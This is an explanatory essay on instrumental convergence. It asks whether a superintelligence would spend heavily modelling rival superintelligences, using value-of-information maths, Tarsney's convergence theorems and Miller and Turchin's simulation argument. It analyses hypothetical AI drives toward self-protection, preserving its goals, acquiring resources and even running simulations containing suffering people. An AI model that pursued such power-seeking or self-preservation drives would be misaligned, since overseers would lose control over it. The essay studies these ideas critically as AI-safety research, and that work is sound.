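# Would a superintelligence invest heavily in modelling other possible superintelligences?

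## The claim that a superintelligence would study its possible rivals

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds humans at predicting events, making plans and choosing means to its ends. It would have the kind of lead over people in engineering, strategy, persuasion and nearly everything else that chess engines already have in chess. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have tried to work out how such an agent would behave even if nobody knows what it wants. A few have concluded that it would put great effort into finding out what other superintelligences exist or could exist, what they want and what they would do.

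Here, a superintelligence's "possible rivals" are other superintelligences, including ones that may never exist. They can be future trading partners or enemies. Modelling a rival means making predictions about it by any method, from a rough statistical estimate to running a copy of it on a computer.

### Goals and the means to them

The argument rests on a distinction between an agent's final goal, which it values for its own sake, and its instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help achieve the final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses buying a plane ticket as an example of an instrumental goal. Passengers buy tickets because they want to be somewhere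 else, and they need not value buying tickets for its own sake.

Agents with very different final goals can share instrumental ones. A maker of diamonds and a maker of paperclips both have to move energy from place to place, and the most efficient way to do so hardly depends on the product. This overlap is called instrumental convergence. Because of it, an observer who doesn't know a very capable agent's final goal can still predict, in broad categories, what the agent will do.

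The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out an early version of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources. They also include a drive to model, but the system models itself, because it needs to understand its own software before rewriting it.

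In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk given the year before, Omohundro said that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited by other agents. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, an adversary can take its money by charging it for each move around the circle. He said that a self-improving AI will consider "all possible vulnerabilities" and not only the threats it currently faces, so merely possible opponents already influence what it does. The remedy he had in mind is self-repair, which works against any exploiter and requires no knowledge of a particular one. An agent that can protect itself against every possible opponent has less reason to find out which opponents it might face.

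Omohundro came closer to the study of rivals a few years later. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he expected systems to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors", and to try to detect deception by others. Spying implies other agents, but those in the passage are within reach and hold something worth taking. Omohundro did not extend the point to distant or hypothetical minds.

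### Where information enters Bostrom's list

Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual form. He wrote that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any urge to do it.

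Bostrom's paper examines five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Information has no heading of its own and appears under cognitive enhancement, in a single sentence stating that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" as a means. Much of the discussion that follows is about exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for its own knowledge. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and storage to keep. Some agents might have final goals that involve being ignorant of certain facts, and some might do better in their dealings with others by not knowing things. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

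Bostrom added in a footnote that in standard formal models, information never has negative value, and it has zero value if it will never affect a decision. He warned that these models often rely on assumptions that are false in practice, including that other agents cannot look inside the agent acquiring the information.

He turned to other superintelligences at the end of his discussion of resources. He wrote that for a superintelligence unsure whether powerful rivals exist, the convergent reasons are "complicated by strategic considerations in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend", and that these complications may be important qualifications to his own examples. In a footnote, he added that such an agent may think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, in which case its reasons for action would depend on its guesses about the simulation.

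This caveat matters because Bostrom's most striking conclusions concern an agent with nobody in its way. He expected an agent about to become the first superintelligence to value cognitive enhancement very highly. He expected unlimited expansion into space from what he called a singleton, an agent that faces no significant intelligent opposition. Those conclusions don't cover an agent that has rivals to study. Uncertainty about rivals seems to be a reason to investigate them, since investigation might reduce it. But the presence of rivals also undermines the simplest argument for gathering information, which assumes that nobody is watching the agent. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's whole thesis and still be unsure whether a superintelligence would study its rivals.

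### How the specific claim arose

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put forward an early version of this claim at a conference on the future of AI. In *Why Now?*, Tallinn (2012) said there are good arguments for assuming that superintelligences would be interested in finding each other and communicating, but he did not set those arguments out. He concentrated on the obstacles: light is slow for a mind that thinks very fast, signals can never reach the remotest regions, and travelling to find others wastes energy. A superintelligence might therefore simulate others instead, searching through possible minds for good partners. Tallinn gave communication as the motive, did not mention defence, and called the idea "just a hypothesis". He wanted to explain why people today find themselves living just before the arrival of superintelligence, which would be a strange coincidence unless something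 produces many such moments.

Two other works from the following years treat an AI's interest in distant minds as a choice for its designers. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) explores a fallback in case the best methods of giving an AI beneficial values prove too hard to carry out. The AI would have goals that make it want to follow other hypothetical superintelligences elsewhere in the multiverse. Such an AI would care about other superintelligences because of a goal its designers chose, so the scheme is not evidence that agents in general would.

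Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* comes closer to claiming convergence. It says an advanced AI would "naturally consider" alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences, for instance when trying to explain why humans have seen no aliens. The article describes an "instrumental pressure" to do so and advises designers to remove that pressure for safety. It also holds that no known limited task requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences, and it does not estimate how much effort an AI left to itself would devote to them.

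The strong version dates from April 2025. Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that our universe is probably a simulation and that a paperclip maximiser is running it. A paperclip maximiser is the field's stock example of an agent with a single final goal and no concern for anything else; the paperclips themselves are a placeholder. Their conclusion follows, they wrote, from four premises:

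- Humans are likely to create a paperclip maximiser.
- Humans are not too unusual among technological species, so such agents arise often.
- Instrumental convergence will cause these agents to devote "significant resources" to inferring what other superintelligences they will eventually encounter.
- People should expect to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like themselves.

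Miller and Turchin supported the third premise, the claim at issue here, only briefly. An expanding superintelligence has to decide how much of its wealth to put into military capacity, and the right amount depends on whom it will meet. Superintelligences that can infer each other's values might also avoid destructive wars, and begin to trade, before they come into contact. Simulating many civilisations on the brink of building AI would give a superintelligence a sample of its likely rivals. These motives are reasonable, but they show only that the knowledge would be useful. Most of the post is about which features of the world such a simulation would explain, from the absence of any sign of aliens to the amount of suffering in history. Even if all these explanations succeeded, they would support the premise only indirectly.

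In July 2025 Miller and Turchin followed up with *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to the supposed simulator. It repeats the claim that such an agent could gain valuable knowledge by cataloguing the superintelligences that civilisations like ours produce, but gives no new argument for it.

*AI creation and the cosmic host* (Bostrom, 2024) contains a related idea. The "cosmic host" is Bostrom's name for any entities whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, which may include superintelligences. In his picture, advanced civilisations model one another's choices and adjust their own accordingly. A 2026 LessWrong post, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, concludes that this picture's assumptions about the motives of superintelligences, and about how far alien and artificial minds would think alike, need better grounding. The strategic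 considerations Bostrom mentioned in his caveat were still largely unexplored fourteen years later.

### Five steps

Calling a strategy convergent is a demanding claim. Arbital's semi-formal test covers every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a workable utility function, meaning a rule that assigns a score to each outcome. A class of strategies is convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of these functions, it seems to contain the best policy an agent with that function could find. The 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, as Arbital acknowledges, and nobody can carry out the count. The test still rules out the common mistake of showing that a strategy would help and concluding that agents would adopt it. For example, paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco would help a traveller get there, but the traveller would have no reason to pay that much if a $400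 ticket did the same job.

Broad strategies pass this test more easily than narrow ones, because a narrow strategy leaves more room for a better alternative. "Learn valuable facts" is very broad, "learn about other superintelligences" is much narrower, and "learn about them by simulating civilisations" is narrower still. Getting from "learn valuable facts" to a large programme of research on rivals takes five steps.

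1. **Information helps.** An agent that knows more can choose better, whatever its final goal. Bostrom accepts this for many kinds of information but not for all.
2. **Information about rivals changes decisions.** The agent must have some choice, such as how heavily to arm or whom to trade with, that would come out differently depending on what it learned. Miller and Turchin concede that intelligent life may be so rare, and the expansion of the universe so fast, that a superintelligence would almost certainly never meet another. In that case the military reason for studying rivals disappears.
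3. **The agent can obtain it.** Rivals may be far away, hidden or not yet in existence, so the agent has to reach accurate conclusions about them from the evidence and computing power it has.
4. **Having it does not backfire.** Knowledge of a rival could expose the agent to threats that would be pointless against an ignorant target. The process of acquiring it carries risks as well: Miller and Turchin note that other superintelligences might regard the simulation of a superintelligence as a hostile act.
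5. **It is worth a large outlay.** Studying rivals has to compete with every other use of the same resources. One commenter on Miller and Turchin's post thought that an agent preparing for war with an unknown superintelligence would do better to build weapons and study game theory.

The conclusion requires all five steps, and it is a claim about convergence only if each step holds for most final goals. The steps also interact. Miller and Turchin allow that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another. Information about rivals would then be very easy to obtain, so modelling them would need little investment. Someone who accepts the first four steps but rejects the fifth believes that a superintelligence would study its rivals but not invest heavily in doing so.

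### A large share or a large amount

"Heavily" can mean that modelling takes up a large share of the agent's resources or that it uses a large absolute amount. For an agent of cosmic size, these can differ greatly. Miller and Turchin suppose that a paperclip maximiser could command thousands of galaxies' worth of resources. If a galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, one billionth of a thousand galaxies is still a hundred thousand stars, far more than any human research programme has ever had. Conversely, a newly built superintelligence confined to one data centre might use half its computing time to model a competitor in another country, which would be a large share of a very small total.

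The share of its resources that a superintelligence devotes to modelling rivals depends on how useful modelling is compared with its other options. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" holds that a rational system moves resources towards whichever use contributes most at the margin, until an extra unit would contribute equally in every use. If the first thousand simulations reveal most of what there is to know about likely rivals, a growing agent could devote more resources to modelling every century while the share fell towards zero. The share also depends on the agent's final goal. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps checking the count because it has no better use for its resources. An agent that could always further its goal by making another paperclip would have a better use for those resources than checking.

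Miller and Turchin think a superintelligence would use a small share of its resources on simulations, but that this share would be a large amount of computing. Their simulator tries to "reserve maximum resources for its primary goal" and makes its simulations less detailed to save computing power. Their argument that we live in a simulation requires only that the absolute amount of computing be large, because that amount determines the number of simulated people, even if the agent uses nearly everything else to make paperclips. In the discussion under the post, one participant compared the exercise to sending a bomber to photograph Japan during the Second World War, and said the post should have openly stated its assumption that each simulation takes few resources.

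## Why information helps with almost any final goal

A paperclip maximiser and a counter of sand grains have different goals, but both must choose actions without knowing for certain how they will turn out. Information helps both because it lets them choose different actions in different circumstances. Decision theorists have proved a general version of this point that holds for any final goal. This proof is the firmest support for any of the five steps from "learn valuable facts" to a large programme of research on rivals. It leaves open, among other things, how much a given fact is worth and which facts to look for first.

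### The value of a signal

Suppose an agent has to pick one act from a menu. It can pick now, or it can wait for a signal, such as the result of an experiment or a survey of the sky, and pick afterwards. The value of the information is the difference between how well it expects to do in the two cases:

VOI = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the signals the agent might receive, and P(eₖ) is the probability of receiving signal eₖ. EU(a) is the expected utility of act a, which is the average score of the possible outcomes under the agent's goal, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent does a. EU(a | eₖ) is the same average after the agent has received eₖ. The first half of the formula is the expected utility of the best act for each signal, averaged over the signals according to their probabilities. The second half is the expected utility of the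 best act without any signal.

If the information is free, this difference is never negative. This result is known as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Suppose the agent would choose act b without a signal. If it waited for the signal and then did b regardless, its expected utility would be the same as without the signal. If it instead chose the best act after each signal, that act would have at least as much expected utility as b given that signal, so the agent would do at least as well on average.

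In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income. The government can impose one tax regime on the whole United States or pick the best regime for each state. In each state, the state-by-state scheme does at least as well as any uniform regime, so it also does at least as well in total.

The theorem concerns expected value, so a particular signal can still mislead an agent into a worse choice than it would have made in ignorance. The agent expects beforehand that the helpful signals will outweigh the misleading ones. Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the expected value of the information is above zero if there is any chance that the signal will change the decision. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the idea in the 1920s, before Good's paper, in a note published decades later as *Weight or the Value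 of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

### A rival that may not exist

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and values every unit equally. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a hostile rival exists and will take 50 units. It can use 15 units to build a defence that prevents the loss completely.

| | No hostile rival (80%) | Hostile rival (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build the defence | 100 | 50 | 90 |
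| Always build the defence | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | 100 | 85 | 97 |

With no further information, the agent's best choice is to go without the defence, which gives it an expected 90 units. If it can find out for certain whether the rival exists, it builds the defence only when needed and expects 97 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 7 units.

Evidence about a distant rival would probably be less reliable than that. Suppose the agent has a detector that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a rival. It will sound an alarm 32 per cent of the time, and half of those alarms will be false, so an alarm raises the probability of a rival from 20 to 50 per cent. The defence is worth building whenever that probability is above 30 per cent, because 30 per cent of a 50-unit loss equals the 15 units the defence takes to build. After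 an alarm, the agent builds the defence and keeps 85 units. After an all-clear, the probability drops to about 6 per cent, so the agent goes without the defence and expects about 97.1 units. The average over alarms and all-clears is 93.2 units, which is 3.2 more than the agent would expect without the detector.

If the chance of a rival is only 1 per cent, the same detector is worth nothing. An alarm would raise the probability to only about 4 per cent, so the agent would not build the defence whether or not the alarm went off. Perfect information would still be worth about a third of a unit, but a detector would have to be right nearly 98 per cent of the time to be worth anything.

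Information is worth most to an agent that is close to indifferent between its options. In this example, the value of perfect information peaks at 10.5 units, when the chance of a rival is 30 per cent, and falls on either side of that. Above about 63 per cent, the noisy detector is worthless again, because the agent would build the defence even if the detector found no rival. A superintelligence that was almost sure it had hostile rivals would therefore have little reason to investigate whether they exist, though it might have strong reason to find out what kind of defence would stop them.

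The gain of 7 units comes from building the defence in the right circumstances, and an agent can sometimes do that without learning what the circumstances are. Ahmed and Salow argue that the real platitude behind Good's theorem is what they call Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. A gambler could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of one metal and a different bet if it is made of another, and never find out which metal it was. A defence that unfolds only when an attacker arrives would work the same way. If the agent lost 15 units when the defence unfolded and none before then, it would expect 97 units without having modelled anybody. Such a defence might fail against a superintelligence that could study the trigger, but where it works, the agent has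 one less reason to study rivals.

### Agents with random goals

Good's theorem shows that free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent with a given goal. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents with most goals would do. Making that claim precise requires a way to define "most goals", which Tarsney (2025) provides in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

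The philosopher Tarsney starts with a decision tree, which is a diagram of everything that could happen from the agent's present position. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies which branch the agent will take at each fork where it chooses. Following a strategy therefore gives each outcome some probability, and this assignment of probabilities is called a lottery. An agent that maximises expected utility values each position in the tree at the expected utility of the best lottery available from there.

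Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goal by giving each outcome a random score between 0 and 1. The distribution of these scores has to be symmetric, meaning that any assignment of scores is as likely as the same scores shuffled among the outcomes. It also has to be regular, meaning that every region of possible goals has a nonzero probability. Agents that score all outcomes alike have zero probability, because an agent indifferent to everything has no goal to pursue. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the distribution, so his results have to hold for every distribution that meets these conditions.

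He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. In each, an agent with random goals chooses between two positions ranked by some criterion.

- The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

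Tarsney is interested in ranking positions by power, which he understands as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. According to his Proposition 1, if one position offers every lottery another does plus at least one more, preferring the larger set is strictly but not absolutely convergent. No agent can do worse with the larger set, since it can still pick whatever it would have picked from the smaller one. For any extra lottery, some goal favours it over everything in the smaller set, as do all goals sufficiently close to that one. Regularity gives this cluster of goals a positive probability. Agents with other goals may be indifferent and choose at random, so the cluster makes the larger set the more likely choice overall.

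In Proposition 2, the smaller set of lotteries lies wholly inside the larger one, without touching its edge. Preferring the larger set is then absolutely convergent, because whatever lottery the agent likes best in the smaller set, the larger set contains a slightly better one, with a little probability moved from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The agent would also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the larger set.

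Tarsney holds that these propositions cover the acquisition of information. An agent that learns before acting receives a signal determined by chance, then chooses from the same acts it had before. It can still have any lottery that was available without learning, by choosing the same act whatever the signal. Free information can therefore only enlarge the set of available lotteries or leave it unchanged. This argument extends the proof of Good's theorem to agents whose goals nobody knows.

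The defence example shows what strict convergence means in practice. The agent can end up with 100, 85 or 50 units, and perfect information adds lotteries that were not available before. An agent with random goals need not prefer more units to fewer. If it likes the 85-unit outcome best, it always builds the defence, and if it likes that outcome least, it never does. Learning about the rival helps only agents that rank the 85-unit outcome between the other two. By symmetry, and ignoring ties, that is one agent in three. The rest are indifferent to learning and in effect toss a coin, so half of them also choose to learn, for a total of two-thirds.

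That proportion stays at two-thirds when the chance of a rival falls to 1 per cent, even though the information is then worth very little to an agent that wants units. Proposition 1 shows which way agents lean, but not how strongly. Tarsney acknowledges that, apart from Proposition 2, he makes no claim about how much more likely an agent is to choose more power, and he leaves such calculations to future work.

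### Where the ranking runs out

Most real actions open some possibilities and close others, so one option rarely offers everything the alternative does and more. Tarsney shows that in such cases, not knowing an agent's goal makes its choice much harder to predict.

An agent facing ten possible outcomes could be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can triple the odds of one outcome, which then has 3 chances in 12, while each of the others has 1. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless would prefer the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where it has 11 chances in 12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless would prefer the second position, where its chance of success is 25 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent in the first.

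Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which almost all agents are easily pleased and others in which almost all are hard to please. It follows that no ranking of all possible positions is convergent (his Proposition 5), even in the weak sense that an agent with random goals is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. Predicting such choices requires knowing something about the agent's goal or the process that produced it.

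This limits how far the theorems support studying rivals. Free information about other superintelligences passes Tarsney's test, but so does free information about the number of sand grains on Boracay. Suppose an agent can carry out a survey that would reveal hostile rivals or one that would reveal unclaimed galaxies, but not both. Each survey makes some lotteries available that the other does not, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. An agent afraid of losing what it has might choose to look for rivals, while one with much still to gain might look for galaxies. The same difficulty arises whenever an agent must choose between studying rivals and using the same resources for something else.

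Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive for nearly any goal. He expects convergence to be much less useful for predicting what agents do in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An agent surrounded by equals has plenty of reason to study other minds, but these results are least useful for predicting the behaviour of that kind of agent.

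Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different part of the reasoning. Like Arbital, he denies that a thing's usefulness for many goals is enough to show that many agents would pursue it, let alone to an extreme degree. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad is writing about power over humanity, but the point also applies to information. An agent could find knowledge of its rivals useful and still refuse to get it by running simulations that contain suffering people, if its final goals gave weight to their suffering.

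Thorstad also criticises an earlier set of theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which count how many ways of shuffling an agent's rewards would lead it to keep its options open. He argues that an actual agent maximises the values it has, not shuffled versions of them, so the count is a poor guide to what it will do. The objection also applies, to some extent, to Tarsney's use of random goals. It is weakest where information is free and the agent can ignore it, because then no agent that maximises expected utility does worse by learning, whatever its goals. Where the choice involves a trade-off, the count matters a great deal, and so do the goals that real superintelligences are likely to have.

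### Agents that would rather not know

Good's theorem depends on several assumptions, and an agent that violates one of them may reasonably turn down free information.

The theorem requires the information to be free, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, along with money. Few facts about distant superintelligences would be free by that standard, so an agent would have to weigh the costs of learning them against the expected gain. The philosopher Wheeler describes a piece of Bayesian "lore" according to which supposed exceptions to the theorem always involve a hidden cost of learning. Even free information can keep an agent from acting. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and always put off its decision a little longer, and that never acts if it takes every such offer.

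Even repairing inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker could exploit, may not be worth the effort. Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by leaving such beliefs as they are if it expects to meet no such bookmaker or refuses all bets. Whether the repair is worthwhile therefore depends partly on which other agents are around.

Another assumption is that finding something out changes nothing else. Skyrms recalls a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also trust itself to handle what it learns. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, and a superintelligence might similarly doubt that it could trust its own judgement after reading a message from a hostile mind.

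The theorem also assumes that knowledge matters only as a means. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapts an example from two other philosophers in which a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and prefers the novel for its suspense. Learning who the villain is before choosing would leave the reader worse off, even if the information were free. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, mentions hide-and-seek, which is no fun without ignorance, and people who have a basic preference not to know about some subject. An artificial agent could have such a preference about anything, including aliens. Tarsney responds to a parallel worry about power by arguing that, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. The same reasoning would apply to knowledge. Built-in preferences against knowing would rule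 out absolute convergence, but agents might still favour learning on the whole.

Some agents have reason to avoid information because of how they handle uncertainty. Ahmed and Salow discuss people who dislike variation in their possible results and will give up some expected gain to reduce it. Choosing the best act after each signal can increase that variation, so these people may prefer to choose before the signal arrives. Other agents cannot settle on a single probability, understandably so when the question is how common alien superintelligences are. They might use a range of probabilities and judge each act by its worst expected result in that range. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for such agents if they are forced to act on it, and that being able to ignore the signal protects them.

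Ahmed and Salow also describe an agent whose observations are inexact. It looks at an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the possibilities to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle, but the agent cannot tell exactly which three remain. If the hand is on an odd number, two of the three positions are even, so the agent thinks even is more likely, and the reverse happens for even numbers. If the agent can buy a bet on odd or even that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, it would do better not to look, because after looking it would buy the losing bet every time. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever works like this. The 80 per cent detector avoids the problem because the agent always knows whether the alarm has sounded.

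For rivals, the theorem's most important assumption is that other agents do not respond to what the agent knows. *Information Hazards* gives several examples in which they do. A blackmailer cannot coerce a target who is unaware of the threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who is visibly blindfolded cannot reliably swerve at the last moment, so a rational opponent has to give way. Promising to ignore the oncoming car would not give the driver the same advantage, because the opponent would not believe the promise. The theorem also assumes that an agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the circumstances it is acting in, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) traces the general problem to games in which they do.

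Prediction can create a similar problem even when nobody is watching, but whether it does depends on the agent's decision theory. In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. The agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is just as reliable about agents who look. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the agent's situation. An agent that follows it would take both boxes whatever it saw inside, and agents who take both usually find the closed box empty. Looking is therefore bad news, so the agent refuses to look even when looking is free. Causal decision theory, which evaluates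 an act only by its effects, recommends looking, and Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for it in general.

Schwarz disagrees, and gives a case where a causal decision theorist should also refuse information. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would choose if it had no evidence about which to pick, and has put a dollar in that box. Someone who saw her do it hands the agent a note naming the box with the dollar, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that the note is right. If the agent doesn't read the note, it will choose the box the psychologist expected and get the dollar. If it reads the note, it will follow the advice and can expect only 90 cents.

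## Which final goals make rivals worth studying

An agent usually has to give something up to learn about its rivals, so it must decide how much the information is worth. Two agents with the same beliefs about a rival can value that information very differently because they have different goals.

### One rival, several goals

In the defence example, an agent with 100 units faces a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 to a rival unless it spends 15 on a defence. Because it values every unit equally, it would spend up to 7 units to learn whether the rival exists.

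Suppose instead that the agent needs only 10 units to achieve its goal and has no use for more. It will succeed even if a rival attacks, so it gains nothing from knowing whether one exists. An agent that needs 60 units would fail if a rival attacked and it had no defence, but it can build the defence, keep 85 units and be certain of success. Learning that there is no rival would only save it 15 units it has no use for. An agent that needs 90 units would have too few left if it built the defence, so it succeeds only if there is no rival, whatever it knows.

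An agent with an all-or-nothing target gains nothing from the information in this example. Building the defence guarantees success if 85 units are enough to meet the target, and guarantees failure if they are not.

Agents that benefit from every extra unit do gain from information about the rival, but by different amounts. If an agent's utility is the square root of its resources, 100 units are only twice as good as 25, so a large loss hurts it more than an equally large gain helps. It would give up about 8.3 units for certainty about the rival. If its utility is the square of its resources, it is more willing to gamble and would give up only 5. But caution raises the value of the information only up to a point. An agent that judged every plan by its worst possible result would build the defence anyway, so it would gain nothing from knowing.

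| What the agent wants | Best choice without information | Value of certainty about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 units | Either | Nothing |
| At least 60 units | Build the defence | Nothing |
| At least 90 units | Go without | Nothing |
| As many units as possible, each worth the same | Go without | 7 units |
| More units, with square-root utility | Go without | About 8.3 units |
| More units, with squared utility | Go without | 5 units |
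| The best worst case | Build the defence | Nothing |

Free information would not make any of these agents worse off, but its value differs between them. How valuable it is determines whether an agent will spend resources to get it.

Learning which kind of rival exists can matter to a different set of agents. Suppose that a hostile rival, if there is one, is equally likely to be either of two kinds, and that each kind requires a separate 15-unit defence. An agent that needs 80 units for its goal has enough left for one defence but not both. Without information it builds one, and it has a 90 per cent chance of success because it fails only if the other kind of rival exists. If it knew which kind it faced, if any, it would be certain to succeed, and it could use up to 5 units to find out. The same agent would have gained nothing from information in the original example.

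### What the goal has to be like

An agent that needs 10 units of resources and has 100 gains nothing by studying rivals, but it could use the spare units to study them without giving up anything it values. Bostrom's agent that makes 32 paperclips and keeps recounting them is in a similar position. If its goal requires the paperclips to last, it might also investigate any rival that could melt them down. In Bostrom's account, the agent keeps checking forever only if doing so uses up nothing it cares about, so even a slight preference for saving effort could make it stop.

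Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested building AI systems with resource demands that people could easily meet, in case robustly safe systems prove infeasible. Such a system would have little to gain from conquest. It would have some reason to learn about rivals that threatened the little it needed, but much less reason to look for partners who could help it get more.

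Whether rivals are worth studying also depends on the goal's time horizon. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or developing advanced technology would delay the delivery, and so would surveying distant galaxies for rivals. A rival that could arrive in a million years matters only to an agent whose success still depends on what happens then.

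An agent planning that far ahead must also expect someone to be pursuing its goal when the knowledge becomes useful. Bostrom thinks agents will usually protect their final goals from change, because an agent that keeps a goal is more likely to achieve it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against this on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so does not fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. If this is right, an agent could begin a long study of rivals, then abandon the goal the study was meant to serve, without making any mistake in its reasoning about means.

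An agent that gives less weight to the distant future has a reason to postpone its research on rivals until shortly before it needs the results. Suppose it discounts future gains by 1 per cent for every thousand years of delay. A gain of 7 units a million years from now is then worth about 0.0003 units to it today, so it would give up almost nothing now to secure that gain. It could still plan to do the research later. Bostrom similarly notes that discounting shrinks the present value of what a future space probe will collect, but also shrinks the present value of the resources needed to launch it by the same factor. The agent loses by waiting only if it would have used the results early, for example to choose which galaxies to claim first.

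An agent whose goal concerns only one region can still have interests far beyond it. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It would have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to build stronger defences and to calculate better ways of running the planet. Such an agent would want to know about any rival that could reach its planet or obstruct its supplies. It would be much less interested in a rival that could do neither than an agent that wanted paperclips everywhere would be.

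Other agents have rules about which means they may use. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might have a final value that requires it to avoid certain kinds of technology. Miller and Turchin, in *Our Reality*, treat the suffering in human history as evidence that the simulator is a paperclip maximiser, since many people's morality would forbid creating so much of it. One commenter replied that even an AI aligned with its makers' values might run such a simulation if it could fake most of the suffering. A rule against causing suffering would then change how an agent studied its rivals, but not its reasons for studying them. It might have to use cruder models or rely on telescopes, and would learn less with the same resources.

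Finally, an agent may care about what its rivals value. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a nation-state can seek power without wanting to obliterate all its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. Suppose the agent in the defence example cares how the 100 units are used but not who owns them. If the rival exists, it is equally likely to use its 50 units in a way the agent fully approves of or finds worthless. With no information, the agent goes without the defence and expects 95 units' worth of good use. Learning whether the rival exists raises this to 97. Also learning what the rival wants raises it to 98.5, because the agent can then build the defence only against a rival that would waste the units. A selfish agent would gain nothing from learning what the rival wants, since both kinds of rival would take the same amount from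 it.

### Agents with random desires

These comparisons assume a known goal, but instrumental convergence is meant to apply when nobody knows what the agent wants. Gallow asks what could be predicted about a superintelligence if its desires were random. His answer is much less favourable to convergence than Tarsney's theorem about free information is.

Gallow distinguishes two meanings of the claim that an agent "will be incentivised" to get something, which people often confuse: that having it would help the agent, or that pursuing it would be rational. Only the second predicts behaviour. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't want to give up the time and he might fail. Knowledge of rivals could likewise be very useful to a superintelligence and still not be worth the effort of acquiring.

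In Gallow's model, every possible outcome gets an independent random score, and the outcomes include what the agent itself does. An agent can therefore like or dislike an act for its own sake. One that loves calculating digits of pi may not want to stop, even to acquire more resources. Gallow proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, an agent with randomly assigned scores is equally likely to prefer either one.

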